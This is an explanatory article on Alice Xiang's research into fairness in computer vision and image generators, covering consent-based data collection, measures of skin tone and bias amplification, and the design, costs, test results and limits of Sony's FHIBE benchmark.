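Xiang's 2024 essay extends the idea of being mis-seen to image generators. Earlier work on fairness mostly concerned allocative harms, in which people lose a job, a loan or their freedom. Image generators more often cause representational harms by showing groups inaccurately or as stereotypes. She cites a 2023 Bloomberg analysis in which women made up 3% of the judges pictured by a popular generator, compared with 34% of actual US judges.

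In October 2023 Xiang asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for a "judge" and got a stern man in black robes and a white wig, in front of classical columns. When she asked for an "East Asian female judge", the robes turned white, the judge smiled and wore jewellery, and sliding doors replaced the columns. Specifying an American judge in a Western courtroom only partly undid the changes. These results apply to the models of 2023, but correcting them was not only a technical problem. In early 2024 Google was criticised because its Gemini model, which it had adjusted to show more diverse people, depicted German soldiers of the 1930s as members of minorities.

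Under US law, stereotyped pictures like these usually give nobody a legal claim, and free-speech protections would make them difficult to ban. An employer who uses a biased model to write performance reviews may be liable, but the company that built the model probably isn't. Xiang suggests requiring developers of large general-purpose models to check for representational bias, so that they at least risk bad publicity.

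Generative models also worsen the privacy problem, because they may reproduce personal information from their training data or imitate somebody's likeness. Lawsuits over training data have mostly concerned copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer. The person in the photo may not know it was used. Even if they find out, removing its influence may mean retraining the whole model. Xiang noted that methods for making a model "forget" could not yet guarantee success.

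### The case against scraped images

Most large image datasets come from web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, usually without asking the people shown. Andrews and colleagues, most of them members of Xiang's team at Sony AI, argue that this harms measurement as well as privacy. Scraped photographs rarely come with the subject's own account of their age, gender or ancestry, so researchers must have strangers guess. This limits the labels to traits that seem visible and adds the strangers' own biases.

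When Xiang's team hand-labelled the people in part of COCO, a widely used collection of photos of everyday scenes, they counted twice as many men as women and over ten times as many people with lighter skin as with darker skin. These imbalances are too large to be explained by labelling errors, but a finer comparison would depend heavily on the labellers' judgement.

A Creative Commons licence doesn't solve the consent problem, because it covers the photographer's copyright and not the subject's biometric data. An opt-out does little to help people who don't know they are in the dataset. Blurring faces may not hide people's identities, since software can sometimes recognise them by their bodies and clothing.

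Andrews and colleagues ask researchers to start by writing down why they need the data, what it should contain and who may use it for what. Ideally, other researchers should review this purpose statement before collection begins. This makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards or gradually expand the uses. It should also reduce the need to borrow datasets made for something else. Of 28 vision datasets used in fairness research between 2014 and 2021, only eight had been designed for that purpose.

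The team wants every identifiable person, including bystanders, to consent through a plain-language agreement and to be able to withdraw easily. For children and others who can't fully protect their own interests, both the person and a guardian should agree. If a child refuses, the guardian's permission isn't enough. Participants might use an online account to choose how their data can be used, or elect representatives to decide.

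In their account, a diverse dataset should vary the cameras and surroundings as well as the people in the pictures. It should also record all three, so that researchers can tell whether a system fails because of someone's skin colour or because of poor light. The people pictured should describe themselves wherever possible.

These recommendations are for datasets used to test systems, which can be far smaller than training datasets, so the cost is more manageable. Sony's FHIBE dataset later tried to follow the recommendations. Because they cover only testing, a company could train its model on scraped photographs and then test it on carefully collected ones.

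### Measuring skin and faces

Even with permission to use a photograph, researchers have to decide what to measure. Many studies of bias use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts people into six skin types, roughly from light to dark. Dermatologists devised it to classify how skin reacts to sunlight. In *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), William Thong, Przemyslaw Joniak and Xiang added a second dimension, hue, which runs from red to yellow.

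They used a standard colour system with one number for lightness, a second (*a*) that rises as a colour becomes redder, and a third (*b*) that rises as it becomes yellower. The hue angle is arctan(*b*/*a*). Two equally light patches of skin would have the same score on a scale from light to dark, but if one has *a* = 15 and *b* = 15 and the other has *a* = 10 and *b* = 20, their hue angles are 45° and about 63°.

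Two popular face datasets contained mostly light, reddish skin and very little that was dark and yellowish. When the team edited photographs to make skin redder, a classifier of the time became more likely to label the person as smiling. Lighter skin made it more likely to label the person as a woman. The method can reveal a bias that a single scale misses, but it measures apparent colour, which changes with lighting and camera settings, so it can't replace information about race.

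*A View From Somewhere* (2023), by Jerone Andrews, Joniak and Xiang, avoids naming categories at the start. The researchers showed people three faces at a time and asked which was the odd one out. From 638,180 such judgments, they trained a model that describes each face with a short list of numbers. Multiplying two faces' lists together, number by number, and adding up the results gives a similarity score, *s*. For faces A, B and C, the model predicts:

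probability that C is the odd one out = exp(*s*AB) / [exp(*s*AB) + exp(*s*AC) + exp(*s*BC)]

Training adjusts the numbers until these predictions fit people's choices. Many of the resulting dimensions matched recognisable traits, such as age, masculinity or femininity, ancestry and hair, although nobody had supplied those labels. The model could also predict judgments about new faces and estimate how much weight different annotators gave to each dimension.

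This lets researchers compare faces by degree and check a dataset's variety without assigning anyone to a race. But the dimensions reflect how the annotators saw people, and another group might see them differently. The faces also came from FFHQ, a scraped collection that Andrews and colleagues criticise elsewhere for lacking consent, so in 2023 the team still depended on the kind of data it wanted to replace.

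### Biases that hide in combinations

A model can exaggerate the patterns in its training data, which researchers call bias amplification. For example, 60% of the people cooking in the training images might be women, but the model labels 80% of cooks as women. In *Men Also Do Laundry* (2023), Dora Zhao, Andrews and Xiang showed that earlier metrics, which checked one attribute at a time, can miss what a model has learned from several attributes together.

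Suppose a model labels 300 new images with the same mix of people and objects as its training data. The numbers are invented.

| Objects in the image | Images | Actual women | Labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine only | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Laundry basket only | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| *All with a washing machine* | 200 | 110 | 110 |
| *All with a laundry basket* | 200 | 110 | 110 |

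Checked separately, neither object shows any amplification, since women's share is 55% before and after. When both objects appear, however, the share rises from 60% to 80%. The team's metric averages the size of the change across every combination of attributes, regardless of direction, so that exaggerations about women and men can't cancel out. Zhao and colleagues tested it on COCO and another image dataset. The metric can only examine labelled attributes, and rare combinations may have too few images for a reliable estimate.

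The team also called for explicit measurement of claims about whole datasets. In *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024), Zhao, Andrews, Orestis Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang reviewed 135 image and text datasets and found that their makers often used words such as "diverse" without defining or testing them. A collection of photographs from fifty countries might still show only prosperous homes. That would matter because Facebook researchers found in 2019 that object-recognition systems were worse at identifying household goods such as soap in poorer countries.

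Zhao and colleagues recommend a method from the social sciences, in which dataset makers say what they mean by diversity, choose indicators that fit the definition, and then check the result. For example, they might test whether independent labellers agree, or whether the measure matches other evidence of the same kind of diversity.

In a related paper, *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023), Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, including Xiang, add questions about speech to the standard forms that dataset makers use to document their data. The questions cover topics such as speakers' dialects, recording conditions and the rules transcribers followed.

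## How has she applied these ideas at Sony, and what does she ask of companies and governments?

Xiang's main attempt to follow her own advice about data is FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, which Sony AI released in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories, and developers can use it for free to test computer vision for bias. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in Nature, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it and what they found when they tested existing models with it.

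### Recruitment, consent and pay

Sony hired companies that collect data from paid online workers. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, because all the materials were in English. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington, mainland China and countries under US sanctions could not take part. All four states have laws covering biometric data, including BIPA, the Illinois law behind the lawsuits over IBM's dataset. FHIBE does include people in the European Union, so the team was willing to work under the GDPR but apparently not under these American laws.

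Participants sent in photographs of themselves, including old ones. A second person could appear only if they also signed the consent form. The recruitment messages warned that the pictures would be public and might be misused, for example to make deepfakes. Sony told its suppliers not to reward people for recruiting others and not to guide anyone through signing up, in case participants felt rushed through the consent form. An outside ethics board approved the study.

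Participants can withdraw later and keep the money. Sony promises to handle a request within 30 days, replace the picture with a similar one if possible, and tell everyone who downloaded FHIBE to delete the old version. Sony doesn't track how they use the data, so it has to trust them to comply. Withdrawal doesn't affect research or software that others have already produced with the picture.

The suppliers had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to the people photographed was 12 times that minimum. This is far better than scraped datasets, which pay people nothing, but the money makes it harder to judge whether people consented freely. About 72% of the images come from lower-middle-income economies, where the payment might persuade someone to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. Paying less would hardly have been fairer, and people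 can withdraw without repaying anything, which reduces the pressure on them.

### Labels, bystanders and fakes

Participants described their own age, ancestry, skin tone and hair. The team asked for pronouns because people disclose them more readily than their gender identity or sex, and for ancestry because racial categories vary between countries. It also collected height, weight and, optionally, disability and pregnancy status, but published these only as totals. Paid annotators outlined faces, bodies and clothing and marked 33 points on each person, such as the nose and elbows.

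Some photographs contained strangers or private details such as number plates. The team used an image generator to paint over them, which changed about 10% of the images, and then checked the results by hand. It compared models' performance on four tasks before and after the images were edited and found no significant difference.

Most of the labels were reliable, but skin tone, on which many bias studies depend, was an exception. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* compares the suppliers' labels with those of Sony's specialists on a scale from 0 to 1. Body outlines scored above 0.9, but apparent skin tone scored only 0.53 for one supplier and 0.48 for another. Comparisons between neighbouring skin tones therefore need caution.

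Sony also had difficulty telling whether the people sending in photographs were the people shown. It collected 28,703 images and rejected 6,868 for poor quality or breaking the rules, and another 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It later removed 3,848 more that looked suspicious, including any it found elsewhere online. Suppliers paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that this well-intentioned approach encouraged some people to submit strangers' pictures.

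After these removals, a specialist searched more thoroughly for photographs of 400 of the remaining people, chosen at random, and found 14 of them online. The team removed those 14. If the sample was typical, a similar search would find 50 or 60 of the people still in FHIBE. Some may have posted the pictures themselves, but others may never have agreed to take part.

### Was it the first?

The team compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets used to study fairness. Most contained scraped images, seven had been withdrawn by their makers, and only four mentioned consent. FHIBE also reverses the usual geographical imbalance. About 45% of its images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, compared with 3% and 34% in COCO, the scraped collection that Xiang's team had previously labelled by hand.

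Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* calls FHIBE the "first publicly available, globally diverse, consent-driven dataset" for evaluating fairness in computer vision. Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* objects that Meta released a fairness dataset called FACET in 2023. FACET is larger, with about 32,000 images, but Meta licensed them from third parties without the informed consent of the people shown, and annotators guessed those people's characteristics.

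Casual Conversations v2, also from Meta, is a better counterexample. It contains 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries, who consented and reported their own age and gender. Most of them face the camera indoors, showing only their head and shoulders, and nobody has outlined their bodies, so researchers can't use it for as many tests as FHIBE. Still, FHIBE was not the first consent-based dataset for measuring fairness. Sony's full claim is true only if seven countries are too few to count as "globally diverse".

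Xiang and colleagues call FHIBE the only dataset with "robust consent" for this purpose. They criticise Meta for publishing few details of how it obtained consent. That is a fair complaint about documentation, but it doesn't show that the consent was poor.

### What the tests found

The team tested existing models on eight tasks. For each task, the table gives one model's scores for people who use "she" and people who use "he". Scores in different rows measure different things, and in the last two rows a lower score is better.

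| Task | Models tested | Example | She | He |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating joints and facial features | Simple Baseline, HRNet, ViTPose | ViTPose | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Outlining people | Mask R-CNN, Cascade Mask R-CNN, Mask2Former | Mask2Former | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Finding people | DETR, Deformable DETR, Faster R-CNN, DDOD | DETR | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Finding faces | MTCNN, RetinaFace | MTCNN | 0.69 | 0.66 |
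| Labelling parts of a face | DML CSR | DML CSR | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Checking whether two faces match | FaceNet, ArcFace, CurricularFace | FaceNet | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Reconstructing a face | ReStyle (two versions) | ReStyle (e4e) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Sharpening a blurred face | GFP-GAN, GPEN | GFP-GAN | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Most of these differences are small, but the one for matching faces is large. FaceNet recognised 60% of genuine matches for people who use "she" and 82% for people who use "he". The gap was smaller for ArcFace (87% and 98%) and smallest for CurricularFace (97% and 99%), the newest of the three. FaceNet also did worse on the lightest skin (60%) than on the darkest (83%), the opposite of what many readers of *Gender Shades* would expect. However, the lightest group had only 69 people.

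The team calculated these scores separately for each group, allowing 0.1% of pairs of different people in each group to pass as matches. The results therefore can't show whether one group has more false matches, the kind of mistake that led to Nijeer Parks's arrest.

Larger gaps appeared when the team combined characteristics. For seven of the tasks, all except face matching, it compared the worst-served group with the best-served one using this measure:

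gap = 1 − (median score of the worst group) / (median score of the best group)

Medians of 0.5 and 0.8, for instance, give a gap of 0.375. The largest demographic gap was 0.38, in MTCNN's face detection, between men over 60 with brown skin and men under 30 with very light skin. Across the tasks, younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry were more often in the best-served group, while older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often in the worst-served group.

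These are the extremes among hundreds of comparisons, so they are a poor guide to the typical difference. The pattern also varied by model. RetinaFace was worst at finding the faces of light-skinned men of African ancestry, while MTCNN was best with light-skinned women of African ancestry. MTCNN's gap between people lying down and people swimming was 0.38, as large as its biggest demographic gap.

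### What causes the gaps?

FHIBE's detailed labels let the team look for explanations. RetinaFace detected men's faces less often partly because more of the men were bald. Women with no visible hair usually wore close-fitting headwear, which left the outline of the face clear. DML CSR did worse on older faces largely because it performed poorly on grey and white facial hair.

The gap in face-matching accuracy between women and men seems to arise because women change their hairstyles more between photographs. A developer who knew only that the model did worse on women might collect more pictures of women. Making the model less sensitive to hair could fix the problem without more photographs, avoiding the privacy risk that worries Xiang.

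Sometimes a performance gap comes from the photographs. Faster R-CNN was better at finding people with dark skin in FHIBE but slightly better at finding people with light skin in FACET. When the team looked only at FHIBE pictures in which most of the body was visible, it found no significant difference by skin tone. Models also did better on pictures from Angola than from Morocco, probably because the Angolans tended to stand closer to the camera with more of their bodies in view. According to the paper's supplement, the analysis is "purely observational" and can't establish every cause. A developer who finds a gap with FHIBE should check for such explanations before concluding that the model is biased against a group.

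### Models that link pictures and words

The team also tested CLIP and BLIP-2, two general models that connect images with text. Given a choice of descriptions, CLIP assigned a gender-neutral one to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. It often got the gender of long-haired men wrong. It was also more likely to describe the surroundings of people of African or Asian ancestry as rural. Some of those descriptions may have been correct, since FHIBE's scene labels don't separate rural from urban places.

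When the researchers asked BLIP-2 why a person was likeable, it sometimes answered "because she is a woman". They also asked what the person in each picture had been convicted of, which no model should answer from a photograph. BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often about men, people with darker skin and people of African or Asian ancestry. These rates are rough because the team counted an answer as toxic if it contained any word from a fixed list, which included "murder" but also "child" and "attempt".

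Both models were old by 2026, but newer work suggests the problem persists. *Melange* (2026) introduces a test with 126,400 computer-generated images. When the models it examined gave biased answers, those answers matched the human stereotype about three-quarters of the time.

Generated pictures don't require anyone's consent, and they make very large tests affordable. But in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2024), Xiang compares generating them to asking an artist to draw all of humankind. The artist might vary the skin tones but still give everyone a similar body and a middle-class American home.

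### How far can FHIBE go?

FHIBE is an easier test than most scraped datasets, because the people in its images usually stand near the camera, in the middle of the frame. DETR scored at least 0.95 at finding people of either gender in FHIBE, compared with 0.81 in FACET. A system that does well on FHIBE may still fail in a crowded street.

The dataset is also too small for many of the comparisons that make it attractive. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, half of which have nine images or fewer. The team's statistical tests required at least ten people per group.

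The images cost about $308,500, or $10.75 each, but Sony kept only about a third of them, so each one it released cost about $30. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000, and neither figure includes the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers. These costs are reasonable for a test that many companies can share, but at $30 an image, a training set of a billion images would cost $30 billion.

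Sony's terms allow developers to use FHIBE only to measure or reduce bias, and forbid them to identify anyone in it. Developers also may not use it to test tools for law enforcement or certain high-risk tools for work, education or immigration. This keeps participants from helping to improve systems they may object to. But nobody may use FHIBE to check police facial recognition either, where Xiang has argued that errors do the most harm to people with the least power to contest them.

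Sony makes cameras, so it has an interest in how the industry measures bias in them. It paid for the FHIBE dataset, owns it, and decides who may use it and for what purposes. None of the models in the Nature paper is a Sony product, so the paper doesn't show how Sony's own cameras would score. But anyone who accepts the terms can run the tests, and Sony published the dataset's costs and many of its faults.

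In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), she said that several Sony teams had checked their models with FHIBE and that many outside institutions had downloaded it. She gave no numbers and no example of a product that had improved as a result.

### Who decides at Sony?

Xiang also leads Sony's AI Governance Office, which is responsible for ensuring that businesses across the group follow its AI rules. She told AIhub that the office carries out ethics assessments with business and research teams, including checks for fairness. She did not say at what stage a product needs an assessment or whether her office can stop a launch.

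The review of FHIBE is better documented. Hutiri and Hoag report that Sony's lawyers, outside lawyers and its AI Ethics Office all examined the project and its privacy risks. Xiang was responsible for ethics at Sony, so the outside ethics board was a more independent check.

Xiang thinks governance is now harder than agreeing on principles, according to MIT Learn's podcast description *An Industry Benchmark for Data Fairness* (2026). If she is right, the most useful thing Sony could publish about its assessments is how often they have changed or stopped a product.

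### AI as a mirror

In *Mirror, Mirror*, Xiang dismisses the question of whether people or machines are more biased. She argues that AI reflects the society that produced its data, so the question makes as little sense as asking whether a woman is more beautiful than her reflection. Her example is StreetBump, an app launched in 2012 that used the motion sensors in people's phones to find potholes in Boston. It undercounted them in poorer neighbourhoods, where fewer people had smartphones.

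More representative data would have corrected that picture of the city. But even accurate data may reflect injustice in society, and developers then have to decide whether to reproduce it. Xiang answers this by separating predictions from decisions. A model that only predicts who will be arrested again may be more accurate if it reflects biased policing, but a court deciding whom to detain should try to remove that bias.

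The distinction is useful, but removing the bias requires knowing its direction. According to the essay, black defendants' higher re-arrest rates are probably due to disproportionate policing. Her own 2021 study with Fogliato suggests that explanation is too simple, at least for violent crime, since police made arrests more often when the offender was white.

Xiang also sees a problem for developers in the Supreme Court's decision on Harvard's admissions. The Court found the universities' goals too vague to measure, but it also objected that the universities tracked the racial make-up of each class too closely. Because an algorithm needs a numerical goal, a developer who sets one to meet the first objection invites the second.

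As in her 2022 article, she treats whether to ban a technology and how to make it fairer as separate questions. She thinks a few technologies may be dangerous enough to ban, but most should be legal with suitable safeguards, which the essay doesn't specify.

### Consent and creators

Xiang opposes "data nihilism", the attitude that AI developers can't realistically respect people's rights over their data and so needn't try. In a July 2026 interview with AI Magazine, she said that web scraping continues because it is "inexpensive and familiar". She told AIhub that FHIBE is a proof of concept showing that companies don't have to choose between unethical data and no AI.

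She has a good case for collecting test data ethically, but FHIBE's costs weaken her case for doing the same with training data, and she accepts that ethical collection on that scale needs more research. She hopes that developers will learn to train good models on less data while ethical collection becomes cheaper, so that they can eventually train good models on ethically collected data.

Her argument about consent now extends to artists. In *Mirror, Mirror*, she points out that an artist who once let anyone redistribute a picture could hardly have foreseen software that imitates their style and competes with them for work. Permission to copy the picture shouldn't count as permission to train that software on it. By 2026, according to AI Magazine, her research team was focusing on responsible AI for creative industries and protecting creators' rights.

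It is less clear which law would protect them. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that stretching copyright to deal with generative AI would make the law more uncertain without securing creators' consent, credit or pay.

Sony has money at stake on both sides. It builds AI, but IEEE Spectrum's *Why Rip Off Creatives If Generative AI Can Play Fair?* notes that about half its business is in creating content. It would therefore gain if AI developers had to buy licences for music and films. This doesn't discredit Xiang's position, because she was already arguing in 2022 for consent over photographs of faces, where a camera maker like Sony has to bear the cost.

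However, the people who make creative works often don't own them. Bot Populi's *Poetry Is Not a Luxury* criticises deals in which Sony Music and other labels license their catalogues to Spotify for training AI tools, and calls the artists' share nominal at best. FHIBE's suppliers had to get consent from every person in a photograph, but a record label that owns the rights to a song may be able to license it without asking the singer.
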